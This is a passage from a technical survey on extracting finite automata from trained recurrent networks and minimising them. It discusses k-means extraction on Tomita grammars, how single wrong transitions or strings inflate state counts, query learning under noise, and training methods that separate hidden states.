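In 2017, Wang and colleagues studied the same question for k-means. They used second-order networks, in which the next value of each hidden unit depends on products of the current hidden units and the input symbol, so each symbol in effect has its own weight matrix. For each Tomita grammar, they extracted a machine from each of ten networks at every K from 3 to 15, and minimised all 130 machines.

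They found that setting K, the number of clusters, higher than necessary did little harm. Once K exceeds the number of states M that the hidden states form, k-means finds M large clusters and uses the other K − M for outliers. The minimiser then eliminates these small clusters as redundant.

This works if every cluster is pure, the network classifies the recorded strings and their prefixes correctly, and every cluster has an arrow for every symbol. A cluster is pure if all its hidden states come from strings that lead the smallest DFA for the language to the same state.

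If a cluster c stands for state s, its hidden states may move to several clusters on a symbol a, but all of these stand for δ(s, a). Whichever transition the most-frequent rule keeps therefore leads to a cluster for the right state. The machine accepts from c exactly the strings that the smallest DFA accepts from s, so any two clusters for the same state are equivalent. Minimisation merges them and returns the smallest DFA, whether K was 8 or 80.

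An outlier cluster is harmless for the same reason. Its transitions are correct as long as the network's next step leads to a hidden state that belongs to the right DFA state.

Minimisation cannot fix a K that is too small, because it can merge states but not split them. If K is below the number of states that the language needs, at least one cluster must mix hidden states from different DFA states. Even a K slightly above that number can fail, because k-means may split one large group of hidden states between two clusters and put two small groups together in another.

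The measurements fit this account. Wang and colleagues rated each clustering with the silhouette coefficient, which compares a point's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. The clusters were poorly separated for K below 6, and raising K further made little difference to the separation. Except on grammars 1 and 2, the extracted machines had low and variable accuracy for K below 8.

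With a very large K, the clustering and minimisation also take longer, and each cluster holds fewer hidden states, so more of its arrows are based on one or two observations.

### Success rates on the Tomita grammars

Wang and colleagues counted an extraction as a success if the minimised machine classified every test string correctly. All 130 extractions succeeded on grammar 1 and half succeeded on grammar 3. The average success rate over the seven grammars was 75%.

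These percentages depend on the range of K. Grammar 3 needs five states, so the 20 extractions with K = 3 or K = 4 could not succeed. The other 45 failures occurred at K = 5 or more, which shows that the size of the smallest DFA is too low a starting point for K.

Some successful machines were larger than the smallest DFA for the grammar, even after minimisation:

| Grammar | States in the smallest DFA | States in the extracted machine after minimisation |
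|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 |

Wang and colleagues' extracted machines went wrong only on strings shorter than three symbols, because their data contained none. For example, a machine that rejects the empty string but otherwise accepts everything without 000 needs a separate rejecting start state, giving it five states. The minimiser correctly keeps that state, because the empty string distinguishes it from q0. The test set also had no short strings, so the machine still scored 100%.

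The network's training and size also matter because they determine how well the hidden states separate. For grammar 3, the procedure could recover the correct machine after ten passes through the training data, when the network still misclassified about 1% of the test strings. For grammar 5, it could do so only after about 800 passes, when the network had stopped making errors.

Networks with more than 20 hidden units gave the correct machine for grammar 3 at most values of K, while smaller networks did so only over a narrower range. Two networks with nine hidden units, trained on grammars 3 and 4, scored 100% on the test set, but their extracted machines scored only 93% and 98%. Minimisation could not have caused or reduced this loss. On longer strings, up to 200 symbols, the incorrect machines made fewer mistakes than the networks. Both grammars reject most random strings of that length,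 and so did the incorrect machines.

### Architectures that k-means cannot separate

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with five architectures of roughly equal size: Elman networks, second-order networks, LSTMs, GRUs and multiplicative integration networks. Multiplicative integration networks approximate second-order networks by multiplying the contributions of the input and the hidden state. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on their training strings.

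Only the second-order and multiplicative integration networks produced correct machines for grammars 5 and 6. On grammar 2, the machines from Elman networks had an average accuracy close to 100%, but only about 10% of them were exactly right. On grammars other than grammar 1, the success rates of most architectures rarely exceeded 50%.

Wang and colleagues relate the difficulty of a grammar to how evenly it divides the strings. If r is the share of strings of length N that a grammar accepts, they define its entropy as the limit, for large N, of

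1 + log₂(r(1 − r)) / N.

Grammar 1 accepts one string of each length, so r = 2^(−N) and the entropy is 0. Grammars 2 and 7 also have entropy 0, because the number of strings they accept grows only polynomially. For grammar 4, the number of accepted strings grows by a factor of about 1.84 with each extra symbol, so its entropy is about 0.88. Grammars 5 and 6 accept a fixed share of the strings and have the maximum entropy of 1.

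A related measure is the number of symbols that must change to turn an accepted string into a rejected one, or the reverse. For grammars 5 and 6 the average is exactly 1. In grammar 5, changing any one symbol of an accepted string means it is no longer accepted, so a network has to use every symbol to classify strings correctly. The average accuracy of the extracted machines fell as entropy rose, except for those from second-order and multiplicative integration networks.

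The poor results for LSTMs and GRUs need another explanation, because these networks had learned their training strings perfectly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks' hidden states for different DFA states may not lie in separate regions, and that the gates in these architectures decode them. If so, k-means, which groups points by straight-line distance, would produce clusters that mix different DFA states, and no minimiser can correct that.

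The query method of Weiss and colleagues supports this explanation, since it doesn't rely on k-means and recovered the correct DFA for all seven grammars from GRUs. But Dave and colleagues later found clustering about as accurate as queries on well-trained Tomita networks, including LSTMs and GRUs. The failure in the 2018 study may therefore be due more to its training procedure or its limit of 15 clusters than to the architectures.

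### Machines that play games

Koul and colleagues extracted machines from policies, which are networks that choose an action at each step, and then reduced the machines. They first trained two autoencoders, networks that reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer, which here could take only a few discrete values. They inserted one where the policy stores its memory and the other where it receives features of the screen.

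The policy then had finitely many possible memory and observation codes and stayed nearly equivalent to the original. Further training to imitate the original could recover lost performance. Each memory code that occurred during play became a state of a Moore machine, so the method did not need k-means.

On the Atari game Pong, the extracted machine had 373 states and 372 observation symbols, and the reduced machine had 3 states and 10 symbols. Both scored 21, the highest possible score. The reduction is by far the largest proportionally among the examples here, though part of it may come from the freedom to fill gaps in the table.

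The reduced machines also made it possible to identify policies that made no significant use of memory. In a Moore machine for a policy without memory, each observation symbol leads to the same state from every state. In the raw machine, a symbol may lead to many copies of that state, so the pattern is hidden until minimisation merges them.

Danesh and colleagues object that minimisation can merge states with different meanings, as happens in the eight-cluster machine for strings without 000. Until it first reads 00, this machine is in cluster 1 or 3 if it has read an even number of 1s, and in cluster 2 or 4 if it has read an odd number. Minimisation merges 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, so the four-state machine no longer distinguishes even from odd.

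The count never affects which strings the machine accepts, so a reader who only wants to know that loses nothing when minimisation removes it. But the count could be the most interesting part of the table for a reader who wants to know what the network computes. The objection therefore concerns the purpose of the analysis, not the correctness of the algorithm.

The unminimised machine is also an unreliable guide to how the network works, because some of its distinctions come from the partition used in extraction. Danesh and colleagues nevertheless started from it and applied reductions they considered easier to interpret, testing this approach on seven Atari games and three control tasks.

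In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud and colleagues turned small recurrent networks into Python programs by converting them to finite state machines and then searching for formulas that reproduce the transitions. This worked on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. For tasks such as arithmetic, a short formula can be easier to read than even the smallest transition table.

### States that merge during training

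In the studies above, all the merging happened after training, but in van Rossem and Saxe's parity network, which had 100 hidden units, some of it happened during training. They extracted an automaton from the network at every pass through the training data, counting two hidden states as one if the distance between them was small.

Initially, the small random weights kept the hidden states close together, so the automaton had few states and its outputs were random. Training then spread the hidden states into a complete tree, with a separate state for each of the 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols, including the empty string. When the training error reached zero, the states began to merge, and they kept merging until every transition led to an existing state.

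Exact minimisation becomes possible only at this last stage. The longest strings in the tree have no outgoing arrows, so the tree is not a complete DFA. Once the automaton was complete, Hopcroft's algorithm reduced it to the two-state parity machine. If the automaton represents the network accurately, the network had learned parity for strings of every length.

Whether the automaton becomes finite depends on the training conditions. Van Rossem and Saxe varied the training set size and the scale of the initial weights, and found a sharp boundary between two outcomes. With too little data or initial weights that were too large, the automaton remained a tree, and accuracy on strings of 100 symbols stayed at 50%, the level of guessing. Otherwise, the automaton became finite and accuracy rose to 100%. All the networks had learned their training strings, so training error did not distinguish the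 two groups.

The raw state count therefore contains information that the minimised machine lacks. Two networks may reduce to the same two-state machine even though training merged far more hidden states in one than in the other. Van Rossem and Saxe observed similar behaviour on tasks defined by random automata and in networks with a different activation function. In a small transformer trained on modular subtraction, they saw merging in the attention patterns but no clear merging in the hidden layer.

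### An attention network with no equivalent states

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, applied exact minimisation to a different kind of machine. They converted two text classifiers, DistilGPT2 and a shortened BERT, each with six attention blocks, into circuits of logical rules. Each token (a word or part of a word) has one of 80 discrete states at the input of every block, for a total of 480 states across the six blocks. The machine has no cycles because the states change from block to block instead of from symbol to symbol.

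Before exporting a circuit to hardware, Li and colleagues removed the states that its rules can never produce. They then merged indistinguishable states by partition refinement, citing David Huffman's work of 1954. They tried two versions of each circuit, which differ in how a token selects the other tokens it reads. The accuracy figures are for classifying the emotion of tweets:

| Network | How a token selects others | States before | Removed as unproducible | Merged | States after | Accuracy before and after |
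|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | integer scores | 480 | 134 | 0 | 346 | 68.3% |
| DistilGPT2 | learned rule | 480 | 57 | 0 | 423 | 54.8% |
| BERT, 6 blocks | integer scores | 480 | 44 | 0 | 436 | 72.3% |
| BERT, 6 blocks | learned rule | 480 | 59 | 0 | 421 | 54.3% |

Unproducible states correspond to unreachable states in a DFA. Removing them cut the storage for tables, rules and votes by only 0.7% to 3.8%. The minimised circuits made the same decisions as the unminimised ones on every example that Li and colleagues checked. The original networks had scored 74.7% and 80.0%, and the minimised circuits kept the considerable errors introduced by converting them.

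The merging step found nothing to merge because the conversion had already removed redundant states. Li and colleagues worked from the output downwards, defining each block's states by what the block above reads. During the conversion they also merged two states if swapping them changed the output of the block above in fewer than 2% of the cases they checked. This earlier merging is lossy, since it can change the circuit's decisions.

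## What minimisation leaves in place

Exact minimisation never changes which strings a machine accepts, so the circuits of Li and colleagues kept every error of the conversion. An extracted machine errs on a string if it accepts the string and the target machine rejects it, or the reverse, so its minimised version errs on exactly the same strings. Accuracy, which compares the machine with the target, and fidelity, which compares it with the network, therefore stay the same on every test set. A change in either points to a bug in the minimiser.

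A defect disappears only if it has no effect on the language:

| Defect | Example | Does minimisation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate cluster | clusters 1 and 2 of the eight-cluster machine | yes, by merging the copies |
| Unreachable cluster | cluster 8 | yes, along with its wrong transition |
| Wrong transition | cluster 4 leads to cluster 3 on the symbol 1 | no, unless the wrong target is equivalent to the right one or no string uses the arrow |
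| Wrong label | cluster 4 rejects | no, unless no string ends there |
| The network's own mistake | an LSTM accepts "25.net" as an email address | no |
| Start-up effect | a separate rejecting start state, because the training data lacked the empty string | no |

The machines that Wang and colleagues extracted for grammars 3, 4 and 7 have one or two extra states because of the last defect.

An error can also prevent correct merges, because even an error several transitions later can create a string that distinguishes two copies of the same state.

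### One wrong transition

In the eight-cluster machine for strings without 000, the symbol 1 leads from cluster 4 to cluster 1. Suppose the extraction records cluster 3 as the target instead. Clusters 3 and 4 both stand for one 0 at the end of the string. Reading a 1 should reset the count of final 0s to none, but the wrong transition leaves it at one.

Without the error, the machine reduces to four states. With it, the smallest equivalent machine has six:

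| State | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 3 | 2 | accept |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | accept |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | accept |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | accept |
| 5 | 67 | 1 | accept |
| 67 | 67 | 67 | reject |

Only clusters 6 and 7 have merged. Clusters 1 and 2 have stayed apart, although their own arrows are correct. The reason is visible in the order of the cuts:

| Cut | Distinguishing string | Cause |
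|---|---|---|
| 5 from 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | on 0, only 5 leads to a rejecting cluster |
| 3 and 4 from 1 and 2 | 00 | on 0, 3 and 4 lead to 5 |
| 3 from 4 | 100 | on 1, 3 leads to 2 but 4 leads to 3 |
| 1 from 2 | 0100 | on 0, 1 leads to 3 but 2 leads to 4 |

The top two cuts also occur in the clean run, and the wrong arrow causes the other two. In Hopcroft's algorithm, the difference appears in pass 6. The splitter (34, 1) cut nothing in the clean run, because the symbol 1 never led to cluster 3 or 4. Now the symbol 1 leads from cluster 4 into block 34, so the splitter cuts that block. If the algorithm adds the half that contains cluster 4 to the waiting set, the splitter (4, 0) then cuts block 12, because the symbol 0 leads to cluster 4 from cluster 2 but not from cluster 1. The run takes ten passes instead of six.

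The split spreads backwards along the arrows, and each step adds a symbol to the front of the distinguishing string. It can affect only states from which some string leads to the wrong arrow. Clusters 6 and 7 lead only to each other and to themselves, so they merge as before.

The shortest string that the machine gets wrong is 10100. It leads from cluster 1 through 2, 4, 3 and 5 to 6, which rejects, although the string doesn't contain 000. The machine sometimes overcounts zeros but never undercounts them, so it never accepts a string that contains 000. Of the 10,609 strings of length 15 without 000, it wrongly rejects 1,627, or 15%. It would still almost certainly score 100% on a sample of 100,000 random strings of 200 symbols, because only about six in 100 million such strings avoid 000.

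If the arrow from cluster 4 on the symbol 1 goes to any of clusters 3 to 7, the minimised machine has six states. If it goes to cluster 2, the result has the correct four, because clusters 1 and 2 are equivalent in the clean machine. A wrong label on cluster 4 also gives six states, but it changes the verdict only on strings that end in that cluster, while a wrong arrow can change the verdict on any string that follows that arrow.

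Some wrong transitions make the minimised machine smaller. If the symbol 0 wrongly leads from cluster 5 back to itself, for example, no string reaches a rejecting cluster, and the machine reduces to a single state that accepts every string. A small minimised machine is therefore not evidence that the extraction was accurate.

At the other extreme, one arrow can prevent every merge. Suppose 1,000 accepting states form a circle, with both symbols leading from each state to the next, and no arrow leads from the circle to a separate rejecting trap state. This machine accepts every string, so it reduces to one state. If the last state's 0 arrow leads to the trap instead, the shortest rejected string has length 1 from the last state, 2 from the one before it, and so on up to 1,000 from the first. No two states are then equivalent, so the smallest machine has 1,001 states.

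### One wrong string

A wrong transition usually affects infinitely many strings. The smallest error affects only one string, yet it can add more states. Carrasco and Forcada (2002), in *Incremental Construction and Maintenance of Minimal Finite-State Automata*, showed how to add or remove one string from the language of a minimal DFA, so that a program can correct a dictionary without rebuilding it. Berstel and colleagues describe the same construction for removal. The construction also limits how many states a single misclassified string can add.

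If a minimal DFA has n states and we change whether it accepts a single string of length m, the smallest DFA for the new language has at most n + m + 1 states.

To prove this, keep the n old states and add m + 1 new ones, c_0 to c_m. Let p_i be the old state that the DFA reaches after the first i symbols of w. Each c_i is a copy of p_i, with the same verdict and the same arrows, except that the next symbol of w leads to c_{i+1}, and c_m has the opposite verdict to p_m. The new machine starts in c_0.

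The new machine moves along the copies as long as the input matches w. At the first symbol that differs from w or comes after its end, it moves to the state the old DFA would have reached, and from then on the two machines behave identically. Only w ends in cm, so every other string is accepted or rejected as before. The new machine has n + m + 1 states, so the smallest equivalent DFA has at most that many.

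Changing the verdict back is a change of the same kind, so the smallest DFA can't lose more than m + 1 states either.

As an example, take the four-state machine for the strings without 000 and reject 10100 as well. The construction adds six states:

| New state | Input so far | Copy of | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c0 (start) | empty | q0 | q1 | c1 | accept |
| c1 | 1 | q0 | c2 | q0 | accept |
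| c2 | 10 | q1 | q2 | c3 | accept |
| c3 | 101 | q0 | c4 | q0 | accept |
| c4 | 1010 | q1 | c5 | q0 | accept |
| c5 | 10100 | q2 | q3 | q0 | reject |

Minimisation can't merge any of the ten states. From each copy, the machine accepts the same strings as from the original, except that the result is reversed for the part of 10100 still to be read. That part is different for each copy, so copies of the same state differ from each other and from the original. Any two of q0 to q3 disagree on infinitely many strings, and reversing one or two results can't remove all those disagreements, so states that copy different originals also stay separate.

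The machine that gets only 10100 wrong therefore has ten states. The machine with the wrong arrow gets 10100 and infinitely many other strings wrong but has six states, so the number of surplus states doesn't measure how wrong a machine is.

The bound is exact if the original language contains every string. The smallest DFA for that language has one state, and rejecting a single string w of length m raises the minimum to m + 2. The construction gives a DFA with m + 2 states, so it remains to show that no smaller DFA accepts the new language.

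The m + 1 prefixes of w, from the empty string to w itself, must all lead to different states. If u and v are two of these prefixes, with u the shorter, and s is the part of w that follows u, then us is w, which the machine must reject, while vs is longer than w, so the machine must accept it. A string longer than w must lead to yet another state, because the machine must accept every continuation of it, while every prefix of w has one continuation, w, that the machine must reject. The machine therefore needs at least m + 2 states.

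One misclassified string of 1,000 symbols can add 1,001 states. Weiss and colleagues similarly found that long counterexamples often made their learned DFA much larger without helping it to generalise, so their procedure always returns the shortest one available.

When several strings are wrong, one copied state for each of their distinct prefixes is enough. Suppose that 0.25% of the verdicts on the 65,535 binary strings of up to 15 symbols are reversed at random. The wrong strings, about 164 of them, then have roughly 1,270 distinct prefixes, so a four-state machine could grow by up to that many states.

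### Where the network's own mistakes come from

A trained network can learn the right rule for short strings and lose it on long ones. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attribute this to hidden states that drift as the string gets longer. They studied it in networks whose weights they set by hand, with one hidden unit for each DFA state and all important weights equal to +H or −H. A unit that has to keep its value from step to step then computes

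h(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(H(1 − 2x)/2)).

If H is below 4, repeated application of h moves every starting value towards 0.5, so the distinction between on and off is lost. If H is above 4, values above 0.5 settle at a stable high point and values below 0.5 at a stable low one. Omlin and Giles tested this on a random 100-state DFA, using 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols. The network made many errors at small H and none once H was above 6.3.

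Training doesn't guarantee weights of this strength, so extraction can pick up states that exist only because of drift, and these survive minimisation.

Networks also make mistakes on short strings. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on balanced brackets until it classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, and their procedure still found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. The email network accepted "5x.nem" and "2hs.net" as well as "25.net", none of which contains an @ sign.

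### Learning from a noisy source

Measuring how far extraction can correct such mistakes requires a source whose errors researchers control, so Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, used random DFAs in place of networks. The DFAs had 20 to 60 states and alphabets of 3 to 20 symbols. The researchers added noise to the accept/reject outputs, ran a query learner on the noisy source, and measured whether the learned machine was closer to the original DFA than the noisy source was.

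The learner was a variant of L* by Kearns and Vazirani, which adds one state per round. It compared its current machine with the source on random strings instead of using exact equivalence queries, with about 1,200 strings in the first round and 35,700 in the 250th. It stopped when it found no difference or after 250 rounds, and then minimised the result.

The distance between two machines is the probability that they disagree on a random string, where strings average 99 symbols. Ye and colleagues define the gain as the distance from the original to the source, divided by the distance from the original to the learned machine. A gain above 1 means learning has removed some of the noise.

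They tested four kinds of noise:

- Label noise reverses the verdict on each string with a small probability, once and for all.
- Input noise changes each symbol with a small probability before the original DFA reads the string.
- Counter noise gives each symbol a fixed value and also accepts every string whose running total, from a random starting value, ends at zero or below.
- Protocol noise applies to DFAs that reject every string beginning with aaa. The source accepts each such string with probability one half.

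The average results for the first three were as follows:

| Noise | Distance from original to source | Distance from original to learned machine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1.00% | 12.6% | 0.07 |
| Label | 0.50% | 4.42% | 0.11 |
| Label | 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.75 |
| Label | 0.15% | 0.027% | 5.5 |
| Label | 0.10% | 0.006% | 15.8 |
| Input | 4.03% | 21.5% | 0.18 |
| Input | 0.92% | 5.42% | 0.17 |
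| Input | 0.38% | 1.26% | 0.30 |
| Input | 0.12% | 0.030% | 4.1 |
| Input | 0.079% | 0.002% | 39.5 |
| Counter | 1.24% | 2.59% | 0.48 |
| Counter | 0.25% | 0.40% | 0.62 |
| Counter | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Counter | 0.079% | 0.11% | 0.72 |
| Counter | 0.025% | 0.035% | 0.71 |

With label noise, the learned machine was closer to the original than the noisy source was when the noise was below about 0.25%, and farther away above that. This threshold is rough, since another experiment with 60 DFAs gave an average gain of 2.63 at 0.25% instead of 0.75. For input noise, the threshold lay at a distance between 0.1% and 0.5%.

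The learned machine can have twelve times the error rate of its source, and the one-arrow example suggests why. In the source, a wrong decision to accept or reject a string affects only that string. If the learner uses that decision to choose a state or an arrow, the error spreads to every string that passes through that state or arrow.

At every level of counter noise, the learned machine was on average farther from the original than the source was. It was also nearer to the source than to the original, so the learner was copying the noise.

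Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the noise. Label noise follows no rule, and they prove that, with probability 1, no computer program can enumerate the resulting language. The proof compares the noisy language with any fixed language K. If the noise level p is below one half, the probability that the two agree on the first n strings is at most (1 − p)^n, which tends to zero as n grows, so the probability that they agree on all strings is zero. There are only countably many programs, and countably many zero probabilities add up to zero, so the probability that any program enumerates the noisy language is also zero. The only regular pattern left to learn is the original DFA. Counter noise does follow a rule, and a learner can track it more closely by adding states.

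Input noise doesn't always destroy the structure. If a DFA accepts exactly the strings of odd length, changing symbols doesn't affect whether it accepts a string. Ye and colleagues tested DFAs with three-symbol alphabets, some of which meet a condition under which input noise provably leaves no structure. At the lowest noise level, the average gain was 11.1 for the DFAs that meet the condition and 1.2 for the rest.

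In about 300 tests with protocol noise, the learned machine was on average only slightly nearer to the original, which rejects everything after aaa, than to a DFA that accepts everything after it. The distance ratios were between 1.18 and 1.31. A source that accepts half of these strings gives no reason to prefer either DFA.

The gain also depended on the length of the random strings. At 0.1% label noise, it was 2.3 for strings averaging 9 symbols, 8.9 for 99, 10.9 for 199 and 1.8 for 999. Ye and colleagues suggest that languages can't be told apart using short strings and that long ones lead to overfitting. The one-string bound is consistent with the overfitting explanation, since a long exception can take many more states to store than a short one.

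### The size of the learned machines

The learned machines were usually about twice as large as the originals, even after the learner minimised them. Each round adds a state, so a run that uses all 250 rounds builds a machine of about 250 states. Minimisation left far fewer, but it couldn't reduce the machine to the size of the original because no two remaining states accept the same set of strings.

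Ye and colleagues reduced the size further by returning an earlier hypothesis. The modified learner saves its current machine every ten rounds. At the end, it goes through the saved machines from the smallest upwards and returns the first that is close enough to the final one. The distance must be at most 0.001 times the probability that the final machine accepts a random string. They compared the two versions on 60 DFAs with label noise:

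| Label noise | States in the final machine | States in the earlier machine | Gain, final | Gain, earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 182.9 | 182.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.50% | 141.7 | 137.0 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.25% | 94.5 | 68.4 | 2.63 | 2.64 |
| 0.15% | 77.5 | 48.8 | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| 0.10% | 67.0 | 44.6 | 6.49 | 6.82 |

When learning succeeded, the earlier machine was about a third smaller than the final one and just as close to the original, but when learning failed, almost no reduction was possible. Looser limits gave smaller machines, but the gain then usually fell below 1. Returning an earlier hypothesis is lossy, since the earlier machine may accept different strings from the final one.

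These experiments don't settle how a query learner behaves on a real network, a question Ye and colleagues leave to future work. The answer probably depends on whether the network's mistakes are scattered, like label noise, or follow a rule, like counter noise. There is some reason to expect mistakes that follow a rule, because LSTMs can count and the accepted email addresses without an @ sign look like the result of a faulty rule.

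### Why size doesn't show what went wrong

Minimisation uses only the transition table, so it can't reveal how an error arose. The six-state machine with the wrong arrow could come from a network that recognises the language perfectly, if the clustering put a few hidden states in the wrong group, or from a network that miscounts zeros after 101. Both cases give the same table and therefore the same minimised machine.

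Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, found examples of both kinds. They trained networks with only two hidden units on Tomita's original training strings, laid a grid over the square of possible hidden states, and extracted a machine from each network at two resolutions. Their procedure amounts to Hopcroft minimisation, so these sizes are already minimal:

| Grammar | Passes through the training data | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | Smallest DFA for the grammar |
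|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 400 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4 | 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6 | 600 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 600 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

As the grid gets finer, the extracted machine should eventually stop growing if the network behaves like a DFA, and keep growing if the network's language isn't regular. For grammar 4, the network had learned all its training strings after 200 passes, but the machine grew from 2,052 to 7,248 states on the finer grid. The large size therefore came from the network. More training fixed this suddenly. The fine grid gave 2,564 states after 371 passes and the correct four-state machine one pass later, though the weights had moved by only 0.004.

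The network for grammar 5 gave 21 states on the coarse grid and 7 on the fine one. A finer grid can't improve the network, so at least some of the 21 states came from the extraction. The correct automaton has four states, and the comparison doesn't show whether the three extra states on the fine grid came from the network or the grid. The coarse results alone, 21 states for grammar 5 and 2,052 for grammar 4, would not have shown that the causes were different.

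Blair and Pollack stress that their test gives evidence, not proof. Kolen gives a reason for caution in *Fool's Gold*, where he followed 1,000 hidden states of a three-unit network that all started within 0.01 of one point. By step 7 some of them gave different outputs, and by step 50 they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. A machine extracted from such a network looks nondeterministic, and Kolen considers it very difficult, and probably intractable, to tell a nondeterministic system with few states from a deterministic one with many.

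He also shows that the choice of partition can create complexity. A point moves around a circle at constant speed, and an observer records at regular intervals which region it is in. If the observer divides the circle into two regions, the records from points at different speeds form a language that needs a stack to recognise. Dividing it into three regions instead produces a language that needs a still more powerful machine, although the points move exactly as before.

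Weiss and colleagues point out that a bad partition can leave unnecessary states "even after minimization". Query methods avoid this problem. In the machines Weiss and colleagues extract, the network's outputs on particular strings justify each separate state.

Even for query methods, the guarantee covers only the distinctions between states. The email network makes every distinction in the 134-state machine extracted from it, yet the machine matched the network poorly because many of its transitions were wrong for strings the learner had not queried.

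A single pair of states can be tested directly. In the six-state machine, 0 leads to state 3, 10 leads to state 4, and 100 distinguishes the two states, so the machine accepts 0100 and rejects 10100. If the network accepts both strings, the extraction introduced the error, but if the network also rejects 10100, the error was already in the network.

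## Reducing a machine that contains errors

Exact minimisation keeps an extracted machine's errors. Removing them requires either a cleaner extraction or a lossy reduction, which may change which strings the machine accepts. The options are to filter the recorded transitions, train the network so that its hidden states separate, merge states by their hidden vectors instead of clustering them, or remove further states from the minimised machine.

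### Discarding rare transitions

Some wrong transitions are based on only a few observations. The simplest remedy is to drop transitions that the network rarely makes. *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* (2019) describes an earlier method that clusters hidden states with k-means and keeps only the transitions above a set frequency. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) also counts transitions and keeps the more frequent ones. Unlike the majority rule, a threshold can leave a cluster with no transition for a symbol, or with several.

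The threshold has to apply to an arrow's share of the steps that leave the same cluster on the same symbol, rather than its share of all recorded steps. Suppose the eight-cluster machine comes from random strings of 200 symbols. Each string can take the arrow from cluster 5 to cluster 6 only once, because it never leaves the rejecting clusters afterwards. That arrow therefore accounts for at most 0.5% of all recorded steps, and a cut-off at 1% would delete the only way to reject a string. If the gap is then filled with an arrow to an accepting cluster, the machine accepts everything. The same arrow accounts for 100% of the steps that leave cluster 5 on the symbol 0. A minimum count is also needed, because each recorded arrow from a cluster visited only once has a share of 100%.

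No threshold guarantees anything about the language, because a rare transition may be correct and important. Koul and colleagues had the same problem with the Atari game Breakout. Their network scored 773, but its discretised version scored at most 423. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. That situation was rare in the recorded play, and the discretised version never pressed the button.

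Danesh and colleagues' functional pruning removes branches from least to most frequent and restores any branch whose removal lowers the policy's score. One machine for Space Invaders had 1,700 states, and at 102 of them the next state depended on what was on the screen. Pruning left 1,314 states and no such dependence, and the score stayed at 1,820. The pruned machine plays a fixed sequence of actions, which works because the Atari games in the study were deterministic. On Lunar Lander, a control task, pruning removed only 11 of 195 branching states and the score fell from 180.4 to 172.2. The method checks the score only in the runs that the researchers tried, so the pruned machine may act quite differently from the network on a screen that never came up.

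### Training the network so that its states separate

Extraction is less likely to go wrong when the network's hidden states form tight, well-separated groups. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) obtained such groups by adding noise to an Elman network during training, as described in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*. At each step, every unit's input receives an extra term, the unit's previous value times a random number with mean 0.

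The noise pushes units that have to give a reliable signal towards −1 or 1, where it changes their output less. If the input to tanh is 0, noise of 0.5 moves the output from 0 to 0.46. If the input is 3, the same noise leaves the output between 0.987 and 0.998. A penalty on large weights drives unneeded units to 0, where the noise has no effect because it is multiplied by the unit's own value.

In Oliva and Lago-Fernández's network for the third Tomita grammar, only four of the 20 units were active, and the hidden states fell into eight compact clusters. They could read the transition table directly from these clusters, without a grid or k-means. Exact minimisation then reduced the eight states to the correct five. They report that they also obtained a correct DFA for every other problem they tried.

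They also tested the networks on strings of a million symbols, after training on strings of at most 100. Accuracy stayed at 100%, while a standard LSTM began to fail on this grammar after about 300,000 symbols. When they pushed a hidden state away from its cluster, the network returned to the expected clusters within a few steps. Kolen had objected that a trained network may lack this stability.

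Other designs build the finite states into the network. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, make a network move at random among a finite set of learned states, which simplifies extraction. *DeepDFA* presents a network designed to learn DFAs. Its activations become discrete during training, until the network itself behaves as a DFA.

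The autoencoders of Koul and colleagues make an already trained network discrete. Each unit in the narrow layer can output only −1, 0 or 1. Before rounding, the unit computes

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x),

which is flat at x = 0, so that values can settle there. The results for two Tomita grammars show how much depends on whether this step introduces errors:

| Grammar | Units in the narrow layer | Accuracy after discretising | States before minimisation | States after | States in the smallest DFA |
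|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 96% | 192 | 115 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | 100% | 316 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 98% | 100 | 12 | 3 |
| 6 | 16 | 99% | 518 | 11 | 3 |

For grammar 5, the wider layer gave the larger raw machine, but only that machine minimised to the correct DFA. The narrower layer made mistakes on about one string in 25, which left 115 states after minimisation. For grammar 6, the original network was only 99% accurate, and neither width gave the correct machine.

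Training for longer can also help. Merrill and Tsilivis compared a network for grammar 6 after two and after 20 passes through the training data. It scored 100% on held-out strings both times, but extracting the correct DFA took far fewer sampled strings after 20 passes. For the first six grammars, the number of states before minimisation also tended to fall as training continued.

All of these methods require training, or at least inserting new layers. They suit someone who wants a network that converts cleanly to a DFA. They are less suited to explaining a network already in use, because a retrained copy is a different network and its DFA may not describe the original.

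### Merging states by their hidden vectors

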